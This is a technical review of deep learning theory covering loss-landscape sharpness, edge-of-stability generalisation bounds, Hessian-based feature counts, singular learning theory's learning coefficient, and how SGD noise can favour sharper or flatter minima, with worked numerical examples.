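In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025), Liang, Cloninger and colleagues varied the arrangement of inputs and found that the benefit of stability depends on how easily planes can cut the data into small separate groups. They first moved the data towards or away from the surface of the ball. The share of inputs within a distance ε of the surface is ε^α, so a small α puts most of the data near the surface. The lower bound on the gap is of order n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)), which for α = 1 is the same as for the evenly filled ball. In ten dimensions, again with constants dropped, a gap of 0.01 takes at least 10¹¹ examples when α = 1, about 6,300 when α = 5 and the data crowd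 towards the centre, and 10³² when α = 0.3 and half the data lie in the outer tenth of the radius.

If all the inputs lie exactly on the surface, this protection is lost. A plane can separate any point on a sphere from all the others, so each example can have its own neuron. Liang and colleagues proved that a network with at most n neurons can then fit any n labels between −D and D with a sharpness (largest eigenvalue) of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003. The output bias alone makes the sharpness at least 1 at any exact fit, so this network is about as flat as an exact fit can be. With one input variable and noisy labels, by contrast, the sharpness of an exact fit had to grow as n². The inputs of the parity task, lists of d signs, also lie on a sphere because they all have length √d, which is why a network could memorise them with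 one neuron per example and still have low sharpness.

By contrast, *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) proves that all the flattest fits have a small error on new data if the noise is low and the network can approximate the true function well. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases, with flatness measured by the trace. It assumes Gaussian inputs, as many examples as dimensions, and labels that depend on only a few directions. An exact fit whose neurons point away from those directions is sharper than the flattest fit, by a factor of at least about √n for rectifier networks (100 for n = 10,000 examples), and no rescaling removes the difference.

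This is consistent with the results on stability, which cover every network below a threshold and not only the flattest, and with the parity task, where the flattest networks without biases generalised. Vardhan and colleagues state that their result extends to networks with biases, because with Gaussian inputs the flattest fits would still have biases of zero. They also argue that the memorising network from the parity task does not carry over to their setting, since Gaussian inputs would not all be corners of the shape they span. Both claims are hard to accept, because d random points in d dimensions are all corners, just as three points in space form a triangle. With biases, one neuron per example can still isolate each point, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the parity task, this memorising network still has the lowest possible trace.

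Real data tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have inputs, which makes them harder to divide with planes. Liang and colleagues modelled such data as a mixture of flat pieces, each of dimension m, inside a much larger space. Under this model, the generalisation gap of every stable network with bounded outputs falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to constants and a term for the number of pieces. The exponent doesn't depend on the larger space's dimension. For example, a plane in 500 dimensions can divide a line at no more than one point, so the problem is close to the one-input case. When they trained networks on data from 20 lines, the error fell with n at nearly the same rate in 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions.

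They also compared two datasets in 50 dimensions, using the same network, starting weights and training settings. On inputs spread over a sphere, the network soon memorised the noise, and its error against the true function was 1.02. On inputs from 20 lines, the error was 0.07. After training on the sphere, most neurons fired on less than 10 per cent of the data and many had large weights, while after training on the lines, many fired on 10 to 40 per cent and had moderate weights. The learning rate set the same limit on sharpness in both cases, but it prevented memorisation only on the lines.

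Handwritten digits behaved more like the lines. Liang and colleagues used the same function to label 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 Gaussian inputs, then trained a network on each set. The network trained on Gaussian inputs quickly fitted its noisy labels. The network trained on digits resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps, and its largest errors were on images at the edge of the dataset, where a plane can separate an image from nearly all the others.

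## Does the width of a minimum count the features a network uses?

The stability theorems connect the width of a minimum to how much the learned function can bend. In 2022, several posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, connected width to a network's internal structure instead. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) argued that a minimum is wide when the network uses few independent features and those features are small.

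### Reading features off the Hessian

The argument starts from the same Hessian as the stability theorems. Differentiating half the mean squared error twice gives products of output derivatives plus a term that contains the errors, which disappears at a perfect fit. With n training examples, the entries are then

Hⱼₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ gⱼ(xᵢ) gₖ(xᵢ),

where gⱼ(x) is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weight θⱼ. McDougall and colleagues treat each gⱼ as a feature, meaning a function of the input. The average product of two such functions measures how much they overlap, much as a dot product does for two vectors.

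Their example is f(x) = a + bx + c·cos(x). The derivatives with respect to a, b and c are 1, x and cos(x), so each weight has its own feature. With training inputs at −π, −π/2, 0, π/2 and π, the Hessian has rows (1, 0, −0.2), (0, 4.93, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0.6). Its eigenvalues are 4.93, 1.08 and 0.52. None is zero, so every small change to the weights alters at least one training output.

If the training inputs are instead −2π, 0 and 2π, the cosine is 1 at all three, so it matches the constant feature on the training data. The Hessian's eigenvalues become 26.3, 2 and 0. Raising a and lowering c by the same amount moves along the flat direction and leaves every training output unchanged, but it changes the prediction at x = π, where the cosine is −1. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is therefore the number of features that are independent on the training data, even though features that coincide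 there can differ at other inputs.

Only the number of features is unaffected by the rescaling objection. With the last term written as 10c·cos(x), the model can still represent the same functions, but the feature is ten times larger and the curvature in c is 100 times larger. A smooth, reversible change of the weights can alter the size of the non-zero eigenvalues at a minimum, but not their number.

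### Discarding information about the inputs

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, arrived at the same count by starting from the training examples. Fixing the output on one example usually removes one dimension from the set of allowed weights. With N weights and k examples, the weights that fit all the examples therefore usually form a set of at least N − k dimensions. The set can have more than N − k dimensions if the output gradients on different examples are linearly dependent.

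The derivatives of the network's outputs form a matrix with a row for each weight and a column for each example. Redundant features correspond to linearly dependent rows, and Hebbar's dependent gradients are linearly dependent columns. The two counts agree because every matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns.

Hebbar argued that gradients become dependent when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. If several inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their gradients are identical for all the weights after that layer. Only the gradients for earlier weights can then differ between those inputs, and rectifiers often set these gradients to zero.

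The parity task shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with 30 signs each, 250 for each combination of the two relevant signs. In the four-neuron network that implements the rule, all 250 examples in a group activate the same neuron at the same level. Their gradients differ only in that neuron's weights on the 28 irrelevant signs, so they span at most 29 dimensions. The Hessian then has at most 4 × 29 = 116 non-zero eigenvalues. In the memorising network, each example has its own neuron, so the gradients don't overlap and the Hessian has 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues. The trace is the same in both networks, but at equal layer size the network that learned the rule has at least 884 more flat directions.

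With only 100 examples, both networks have 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the count no longer distinguishes them. This seriously limits its use for large networks, because the count cannot exceed the number of training outputs. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had 1.65 million weights, and its 50,000 training images give 500,000 outputs. Under squared loss, any exact fit would leave at least 1.15 million flat directions, whether the labels were true or random.

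In Hebbar's own experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the dimension of the solution set was also a poor predictor of which solution training would find. As the networks grew relative to the data, training found solutions with extra flat directions less often, but the networks' behaviour on new inputs became more consistent between runs. Readers of the post also questioned the term "information loss". Merging inputs tends to make gradients dependent, but the dependence can have other causes. Unless "information loss" is defined separately, it may only be another name for the dependence.

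### Modules and free directions

Part of the interest in width came from the hope that it could explain why networks might divide into modules. A module computes a lot internally but passes only a few numbers to the rest of the network. There should be many ways to rearrange its interior without changing those numbers, so a modular network should have many flat directions.

But a whole network is also a module, with its output as the interface, and its internal weights have the same freedom to vary. Dividing the network in two even seems to reduce that freedom, because the weights must then preserve the signals between the modules as well as the final output.

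Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, answered this objection by asking whether free directions interfere with one another. With three weights and the loss w₁², w₂ and w₃ can move together in any combination without raising the loss. With the loss w₁²w₂², either weight can move away from (0, 0) alone, but moving both raises the loss. The zero-loss set is a one-dimensional cross, although there seem to be two free directions at its centre. Free directions in different modules can't interfere in this way if the modules exchange no signals, so separate modules leave the weights more room to move, all else being equal.

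A connection between modules reduces the number of free directions by an amount that depends on the connection's strength and the permitted loss. In their approximation, at a permitted loss of 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.01 or less has no effect, and two connections of strength 0.1 together remove as many free directions as one of strength 1.

The argument holds the weights between modules fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that letting those weights vary might add free directions that favour less modular networks, and that low-loss modular solutions may be rare. They therefore don't conclude that modular networks reliably have wider minima, although they know of no opposing advantage for non-modular ones.

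They also identified three internal patterns that produce flat directions. The first is dependence among a layer's activations. If two neurons always have equal activations and feed a layer of 100 neurons, each of the 100 can shift weight from one to the other, which gives 100 flat directions. A low effective rank, which some optimisers tend to produce more than others, therefore widens a minimum. The second is dependence in how the output responds to the next layer, so that changes to different neurons there can cancel out. The third is a pair of rectifiers that fire on the same examples, because the layer before can mix their signals and the layer after can undo the mixing.

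Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that removing these redundancies would make a network easier to interpret. In follow-up work, the resulting coordinates were much less useful in language models than in small networks.

### What the feature count leaves out

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* objects that the Hessian contains no information about the network beyond what is already in the output gradients. The rest of its formula comes from the loss function, whose derivatives measure how far the outputs are from the labels. The gradients matter more directly because they make up the neural tangent kernel, a table of gradient overlaps between pairs of inputs, which approximates how training on one input changes the output on another. Unlike the Hessian, the kernel can include inputs outside the training set.

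The cosine example supports this criticism. Replacing cos(x) with the wavier function −¼ + ½cos(x) + ¾cos(2x) changes the values at the five original inputs from −1, 0, 1, 0 and −1 to 0, −1, 1, −1 and 0, but leaves every entry of the Hessian the same. The Hessian gives three independent features in both cases, but does not show which three they are.

A commenter on McDougall and colleagues' post objected that "feature" had become another name for an entry in the output gradient. Bushnaq replied that a feature is the activation of a neuron or of a combination of neurons. A deep network might compute a cosine over many layers, but if its last layer uses that cosine, cos(x) still appears in the gradient. Bushnaq also described the whole argument as only "a suggestive hint". The example is also unusually convenient, because its output is linear in the weights, so its gradient doesn't depend on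 them.

The reply works best for the last layer. In earlier layers, each gradient entry is the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the receiving neuron's input. If an attention layer has saturated, small changes no longer pass through it, and the count can leave out features that the network relies on. Under cross-entropy, a confident classifier can also appear to use fewer features than it does.

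The idea that each basin in the loss corresponds to its own algorithm is also doubtful. During grokking, a network can build up a general method while memorised answers still produce most of its output, and the loss shows no visible boundary between the two. Counting every mixture of the two methods as a separate algorithm with its own basin would make the correspondence true by definition, but then a plot of the loss couldn't show where one basin ends and another begins.

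*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes a network trained on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. Either was enough to determine the label, and the network learned to use both. The loss rose noticeably in directions that weakened the circuit for one and kept the circuit for the other, with curvature in the range of the ten or so largest Hessian eigenvalues. The experimenters had expected to find a flat direction of this kind, because the remaining circuit could still solve the task. Farther out, each circuit had its own sloping valley, and both valleys led down into a single basin, which therefore contained two algorithms.

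A simple calculation explains the slope. Suppose each circuit assigns probability 1 to the correct class on 90 per cent of the images and equal probability to all ten classes on the rest. Its cross-entropy loss alone is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. If the two circuits fail independently, both fail on only 1 per cent of the images, and the combined loss is 0.023. Losing either circuit therefore raises the loss tenfold, so two features can predict the same label without being redundant in the sense that produces a flat direction.

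### The learning coefficient

Counting zero eigenvalues also treats all flat directions alike, even though the loss can rise faster along some than others. For example, the losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0, but w⁶ stays low over a longer interval.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, replaces the count with a measure of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly.

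For the loss w^(2k), the permitted weights lie between −ε^(1/(2k)) and ε^(1/(2k)). The interval has length 2ε^(1/(2k)), so λ = 1/(2k).

| Loss | Curvature at 0 | Learning coefficient | Interval with loss up to 0.01 | Interval with loss up to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² (k = 1) | 2 | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ (k = 2) | 0 | 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| w⁶ (k = 3) | 0 | 1/6 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The coefficient also works when free directions interfere with each other. The loss w₁⁴w₂⁶ is zero along both axes. For a given w₁, it is at most ε when |w₂| is at most ε^(1/6)|w₁|^(−2/3). Adding up these intervals for w₁ between −1 and 1 gives an area of about 12ε^(1/6), so the coefficient at the origin is 1/6. The strip along the other axis shrinks faster, as ε^(1/4), so it doesn't change the exponent.

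When the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares, the coefficient λ is half the number of squares, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a network has ten weights but only eight squares appear in the loss, λ is 4. On the parity task with 1,000 examples, λ for the training loss is 500 in the memorising network and at most 58 in the four-neuron one. Rescaling does not change λ. In the two-weight rectifier network, λ is 1/2 at every minimum, although the trace varied fiftyfold between minima that compute the same function.

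Trained networks are rarely at an exact minimum, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen positive loss ε instead of letting ε go to zero. The exponent then depends on the ε chosen. For the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴, the fourth power dominates at ε = 0.0001 and the exponent is about 1/4, but at ε = 10⁻¹² the square dominates and the exponent is about 1/2. Bushnaq and colleagues also replace the training loss with the change in the network's outputs, because different functions can have the same average loss.

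In Bayesian learning, the coefficient helps determine which solutions are probable. The posterior is the probability of each setting of the weights after seeing the data. Up to smaller terms, a region's posterior probability decreases exponentially with

nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples and L is the region's lowest loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complicated one, but its coefficient is lower by 10. At 1,000 examples, the loss term costs the simple solution 10 and its lower coefficient saves 69, so it is much more probable. The two are equal at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the more accurate solution wins. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, worry about the same trade-off in AI alignment, because training might settle on a simple solution that only approximates what its designers intended.

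The coefficient also has a proven link to error on new data, which the feature count lacks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected excess error of Bayesian prediction as λ/n. The result assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution, and that predictions average over the posterior instead of using one trained network.

### Coefficients measured during training

Mathematicians know the exact coefficient for only a few kinds of network. For others, researchers estimate it by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones and recording how much the loss rises on average. These estimates often change when a network's internal structure changes.

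Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a language model with about 3 million weights through 50,000 training steps. They divided training into stages wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off, then looked for changes in the model. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences. It then formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. They identified no significant change in the last stage.

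A falling coefficient did not always mean better generalisation. In a second transformer, which solved regression problems from examples in its input, the coefficient fell sharply late in training as many normalisation weights went to zero. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The fall seems to reflect a simpler function structure, whose effect depended on the inputs. Hessian statistics did not clearly show the boundaries between stages in this model. Hoogland and colleagues note that they have not established a causal link between the coefficient and the changes in structure.

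Researchers have since measured the coefficient for parts of a network as well. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes how these refined coefficients have helped them track attention heads as they specialise.

Grokking allows a direct comparison of the coefficient with the Hessian. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the coefficient, which they estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out examples improved, although training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian followed nearly the same course until the networks had generalised, but then it rose while the coefficient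 kept falling. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the representation but made the loss steeper in the directions that remained in use.

The measured curves are stronger evidence than Cullen and colleagues' formulas for the two kinds of solution. For these networks, the formula for memorisation, which treats the first layer as frozen, gives a coefficient of at most 27,136, while the standard formula for a network that has learned features gives 80,896. The general solution has the lower coefficient only if it effectively uses fewer than about a third of its neurons, which the paper allows for. The final coefficient also grew in proportion to layer size, although networks of every size generalised, so a higher coefficient in a larger network need not mean worse predictions. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand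 grokking & other phase transitions*, likewise found that small networks followed some of the theory's predicted scaling laws but not others.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to use the coefficient to control what a network learns. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. One algorithm checks the nesting, and another only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects, so both algorithms could fit it perfectly. The omitted strings served as the test. With the original data, most networks learned to count, and the average test accuracy was 31 per cent.

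Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one algorithm's coefficient more than the other's. They first added strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both algorithms reject these strings, but adding them raised the coefficient of the nesting solutions and hardly changed that of the counting solutions. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, with an average test accuracy of 0.4 per cent.

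A second kind of string was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solutions. Instead, it lowered the coefficients of both the counting and nesting solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. More networks then learned nesting, and average test accuracy rose to 50 per cent. The relative change in the coefficients matched the direction of the result both times, although the mechanism predicted for the second was wrong. The added strings also change the gradients used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the coefficient itself caused the shift.

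### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Wang and Murfet's method assumes that SGD finds the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favours. They call this assumption a hypothesis, not a theorem. In Bayesian learning, probability can move from one region to another as data accumulate, however far apart the regions are. SGD instead moves a single set of weights along a path, usually on a fixed dataset. Murfet told Filan that reasoning from one process to the other has no rigorous justification yet.

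Researchers have tried to narrow the gap in several ways. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, modelled late training as diffusion through a porous material. With reasonable settings, the model's long-run distribution of weights is a softened version of the posterior, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) assumes less, treating only the neighbourhood of the current weights as a Bayesian model. Researchers can then study the structure of a trained network without assuming that SGD produced the most probable one, but the support for this approach is mostly empirical.

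The most direct result on training dynamics is in Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), which studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. Suppose the loss is w₁⁴w₂⁶ and the weights start on the line w₁ = 0, where the coefficient is 1/4. The low-loss strip around that line widens towards the origin, and the noise makes the weights drift that way. Once they reach the origin, they move onto the line w₂ = 0, where the coefficient is 1/6, and stay there. Larsson's analysis suggests that, for smooth losses in general, the weights keep moving to regions of lower coefficient as long as a zero-loss path leads there.

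Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to this behaviour, and the method does not cover rectifier networks, whose loss has kinks. SGD's noise also differs from equal noise in every direction, which would keep moving the weights along the zero-loss set. Under squared loss, each example's gradient is its error multiplied by its output gradient, so at an exact fit every such gradient is zero and SGD without added noise would stop.

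Gradient descent without noise can also get stuck in a local minimum forever, whereas a Bayesian sampler with any nonzero noise will eventually leave it (*Phase Transitions in Attention*, 2026).

The sloped-valleys experiments suggest another difference, which is that SGD tends to find solutions it can learn in pieces. As a rough illustration, suppose training had to guess each relevant weight with a one-in-two chance of being right. A single circuit of 15 weights would take about 33,000 attempts. Two circuits of 10 weights would take about 1,000 attempts each if each lowered the loss by itself. A preference for simplicity would favour the single circuit because it depends on fewer weights, but a search that follows immediate improvements in the loss would find the two smaller circuits sooner.

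## A linear network in which SGD can prefer sharper solutions

The old explanation starts with the claim that training prefers wide minima. For SGD, the evidence is mixed. Keskar and colleagues found that small batches, whose gradients are noisier, led to wider minima than large ones, and theorists have since tried to prove that gradient noise favours width. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states a strong form of the claim. It compares how likely SGD is to be near each minimum in the long run, and measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each direction in weight space affects the network's predictions. Of two minima with equal loss, the sharper is less likely by a factor of about the ratio of their sharpness raised to the power of half the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a minimum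 that is 1 per cent sharper would be about 145 times less likely. That figure assumes equal curvature in every direction, a simplification acknowledged in the paper.

But sharpness often rises during training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimated that it grew over successive stages of pretraining in five language models. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for a long time before lowering it, sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. The stability limit of 2/η explains the timing, since a lower learning rate η permits sharper solutions, but it doesn't explain why the weights move towards them. The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but still lack a quantitative explanation for realistic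 nonlinear ones.

### The starting point affects whether sharpness rises or falls

Sharpness can rise during training even if the optimiser doesn't prefer sharp solutions, because the weights may have started somewhere flatter than any solution. To separate this effect from a preference for sharpness, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies a network whose final sharpness can be calculated exactly. The paper measures sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

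Their network multiplies the input by several weight matrices, with no rectifiers in between. A fixed linear rule, called the teacher, produces the correct outputs, and noise is added to give the training labels. The simplest interesting case has two layers, two inputs and two outputs, and a teacher that returns the input unchanged:

f(x) = W₂W₁x, y = x + ε.

The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Every pair of matrices with W₂W₁ equal to the identity is a minimum. One family of minima has a and b on the diagonal of W₁, 1/a and 1/b on the diagonal of W₂, and zeros elsewhere. The trace of the Hessian is then

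T = 2(a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²).

The flattest minima have T = 8, for example at a = b = 1. At a = 10 and b = 1, T is about 204. All these networks compute the same function.

If the initial weights are random with variance s, the expected initial sharpness is 16s. This is 8 for s = 0.5, a standard choice for layers of this size, and 32 for s = 2. If SGD always ends at a sharpness of 18.7, as it does in one of the cases below, then sharpness rises from 8 but falls from 32, even though SGD's preference is the same in both.

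Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with a deeper linear network, which reached the same sharpness from starting points of very different sharpness. In the two-layer case, halving all the labels halves the final sharpness but does not change the initial sharpness, so it can turn a rise into a fall. The learning rate can also prevent a rise, as it did in the experiments in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* when it was high enough to keep sharpness below its starting value.

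Xu and colleagues therefore compare the final sharpness with that of the flattest solution instead of the starting point:

T = T_min + Δ_SGD.

The first part, T_min, is the lowest sharpness at which this architecture can solve the task, whichever optimiser is used. Only the excess, Δ_SGD, is due to SGD.

### SGD penalises the fluctuation of gradients

The preference comes from the size of the steps and the randomness of the batches. Suppose the loss is ½aw², with ηa = 0.1. One step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Continuous descent for the same amount of training would multiply it by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048, because the gradient shrinks along the way. Adding η/4 times the squared gradient to the loss makes continuous descent slightly faster and changes the multiplier to e^(−0.105), or 0.9003, which is very close to that of the actual step. Large steps on the original loss therefore behave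 like continuous descent on a slightly different loss.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive this correction for general losses. For SGD, averaging over batches gives

F(w) = L(w) + (η/4) · average of ‖g_B(w)‖²,

where g_B is the gradient on a batch B. The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the spread of the batch gradients around it. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so only the spread remains. It is the penalty in the derivation by Smith and colleagues that Grosse presents.

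For batches of b independent examples, this spread is 1/b times the average squared length of a single example's gradient, which I will call the fluctuation. As the learning rate goes to zero, the fluctuation affects SGD's preference only among minima of equal loss. Full-batch gradient descent has no such preference, because its penalty is zero at every minimum.

The fluctuation is related to curvature, but the two can differ. With squared error, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the outputs, and once the network has learned the teacher's rule, the remaining error is the label noise. If the noise is independent of the inputs and independent across outputs,

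fluctuation = Σₖ σₖ² · average of ‖∇fₖ(x)‖²,

where σₖ² is the noise variance of output k. The trace of the Hessian is the same sum without the factors σₖ². When all outputs are equally noisy, the two are proportional, so the solution with the smallest fluctuation is also the flattest. When some outputs are much less noisy than others, the network can be very sensitive to its weights in those outputs at little cost in fluctuation. With a single output the two are always proportional, and Xu and colleagues point out that earlier theory on label noise covered only that case.

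### Unequal noise in a two-layer network

Let the first output have noise variance 1 and the second σ². In the two-layer network above, the fluctuation is

(1 + σ²)(a² + b²) + 2(1/a² + σ²/b²).

The first term comes from the gradients of the second layer and the second term from those of the first. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a² = √(2/(1 + σ²)) and b² = σa². Putting these values into the formula for T gives

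T = √2 · √(1 + σ²) · (1 + 1/σ) + 2√2 · (1 + σ)/√(1 + σ²),

which agrees with the general theorem of Xu and colleagues for two layers. For σ = 1, both terms are 4 and T is 8, the minimum. For σ = 0.1, the terms are 15.63 and 3.10, so T is 18.73, of which 10.73 is the excess due to SGD.

| Noise variances | Fluctuation at the flattest solution | Lowest fluctuation | Trace at lowest fluctuation | Largest eigenvalue there |
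|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 5 | 4.74 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 4.04 | 3.13 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 146 | 72 |

For variances of 1 and 0.01, a is 1.19 and b is 0.38, so the weight from the second hidden unit to the second output is 1/b, or 2.67. Making b small keeps the second hidden unit's activation small, which shrinks the gradients that the noisy first output produces in the weights leaving that unit. The large weight that compensates for the small b carries back only the second output's noise, which is slight. But it also makes the loss very sensitive to changes in the first-layer weights into that unit, so the solution is sharp.

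As σ goes to zero, the final sharpness grows without limit, while the sharpness of the flattest solution stays at 8. For deeper networks with D layers, Xu and colleagues prove that the final sharpness lies between constant multiples of D√κ and Dκ, where κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. With ten layers and variances of 1 and 0.01, their formula gives a sharpness of about 117, compared with a minimum of 40.

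### Experiments with SGD and full-batch descent

The theorem describes the minima of the modified objective, so Xu and colleagues also ran SGD itself. They trained three-layer linear networks on a stream of new examples. With equal noise, sharpness settled at the predicted minimum. With noise standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, sharpness kept rising above that minimum. The rise stopped when they switched partway through from small-batch SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which is good evidence that batch noise caused it. The rise that Cohen and colleagues observed must have another cause, since they used full-batch descent from the start.

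Nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. In one experiment, a ReLU network with four hidden units learned from a teacher network with 100. It reached a sharper solution when the noise on its two outputs had standard deviations of 3 and 0.03 than when both were 3. Small transformers and recurrent networks also reached sharper solutions as the noise became less equal, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The effect levelled off when the inequality was extreme, which the team attributes to the very long training needed to reach the sharpest minima.

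The experiment on handwritten digits is harder to interpret. The team added Gaussian noise to the label vectors and then applied softmax, so that each label remained a set of probabilities. Because softmax is nonlinear, changing the noise in some classes also changes the average label. The two networks therefore had different functions to learn, and some of the difference in sharpness may be due to T_min. Under cross-entropy, differences in confidence can also affect the Hessian. The squared-error experiments avoid both problems.

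Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could help explain rising sharpness in language models, since a word such as "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. They did not test this on a language model.

The theory also depends on noise that the network cannot fit. When the network fits the data exactly, the fluctuation is zero, so the theory gives no reason to expect SGD to reach one such minimum rather than another. It applies more naturally to training on a stream of new data than to the networks of Zhang and colleagues, which memorised their labels.

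### Larger learning rates can reverse the effect

The modified objective includes only the first correction for step size. Ziyin and colleagues derive the next one, which is proportional to η² and favours flatter solutions. In one of their runs with a two-layer linear network, sharpness first fell and then rose while the fluctuation decreased, as the first correction predicts. Later, sharpness and fluctuation rose together, which the first correction cannot explain.

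The stability limit also rules out some solutions the theory predicts. With noise variances of 1 and 0.01, the solution with the lowest fluctuation has a largest eigenvalue of 8.5, so SGD can settle there only if the learning rate is below about 0.23. The flattest solution has a largest eigenvalue of 2 and remains stable up to a rate of 1. At a rate of 0.5, SGD would have to end at a flatter solution than the one with the lowest fluctuation.

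Close to the stability limit, noise can lower sharpness directly. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain how, measuring sharpness by the largest eigenvalue. At the limit, the weights swing back and forth along the steepest direction. Because the curvature itself varies from place to place, wide swings push the weights towards flatter regions, while the ordinary downhill movement pushes them towards sharper ones. Batch noise adds to the swings, so the two pushes balance at a lower sharpness:

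sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσᵤ²/(4α).

Here α is the strength of the push towards sharper regions, β measures how quickly sharpness changes across nearby weights, and σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. Halving the batch size doubles σᵤ², so it should also double the gap below 2/η.

They tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. A fully connected network ended at a sharpness of 207.8 with full-batch gradient descent, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The difference was much larger in a convolutional network, which ended at 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. The gap grew slightly faster than predicted as batches shrank.

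These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who acknowledge that a very large learning rate might suppress the sharpening they found. Batch noise can move the weights to sharper solutions when the learning rate is small and the noise is unequal, and to flatter ones when training is near the stability limit. Liao and colleagues' explanation of why small batches lead to wider minima applies only to the second case.

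### Low norm against low sharpness

Even without batch noise, a large learning rate changes more than sharpness. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compared networks trained by full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights to the same training loss, with many different learning rates. It measured their sharpness, again defined as the largest eigenvalue, and the norm of their weights, mainly the sum of the weights' absolute values.

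The final norm and sharpness hardly depended on the learning rate η below a critical value of about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that training reaches with extremely small steps. Above that value, the final sharpness fell roughly as 2/η and the norm rose. The same trade-off appeared in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in vision transformers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy loss, the final sharpness was lower than 2/η because it dropped again late in training.

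The learning rate's effect on test loss was less regular. Learning rates below the critical one never gave the lowest test loss. In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 MNIST images with squared error, test loss fell and then rose as the learning rate increased. On CIFAR-10, this pattern was weaker with cross-entropy and absent with squared error.

A small model shows why the two properties conflict. It predicts

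f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + … ,

so the coefficient on each input is βᵢ = wᵢ². This is a diagonal linear network, and it trains on a single example with positive inputs x and label y. At any exact fit, the sum of the coefficients is the squared length of the weight vector, and the sharpness is 4Σxᵢ²βᵢ. To contribute 1 to the prediction, input i needs a coefficient of 1/xᵢ, which adds 1/xᵢ to the norm and 4xᵢ to the sharpness. The solution of lowest norm therefore uses only the largest input, and the flattest solution uses only the smallest.

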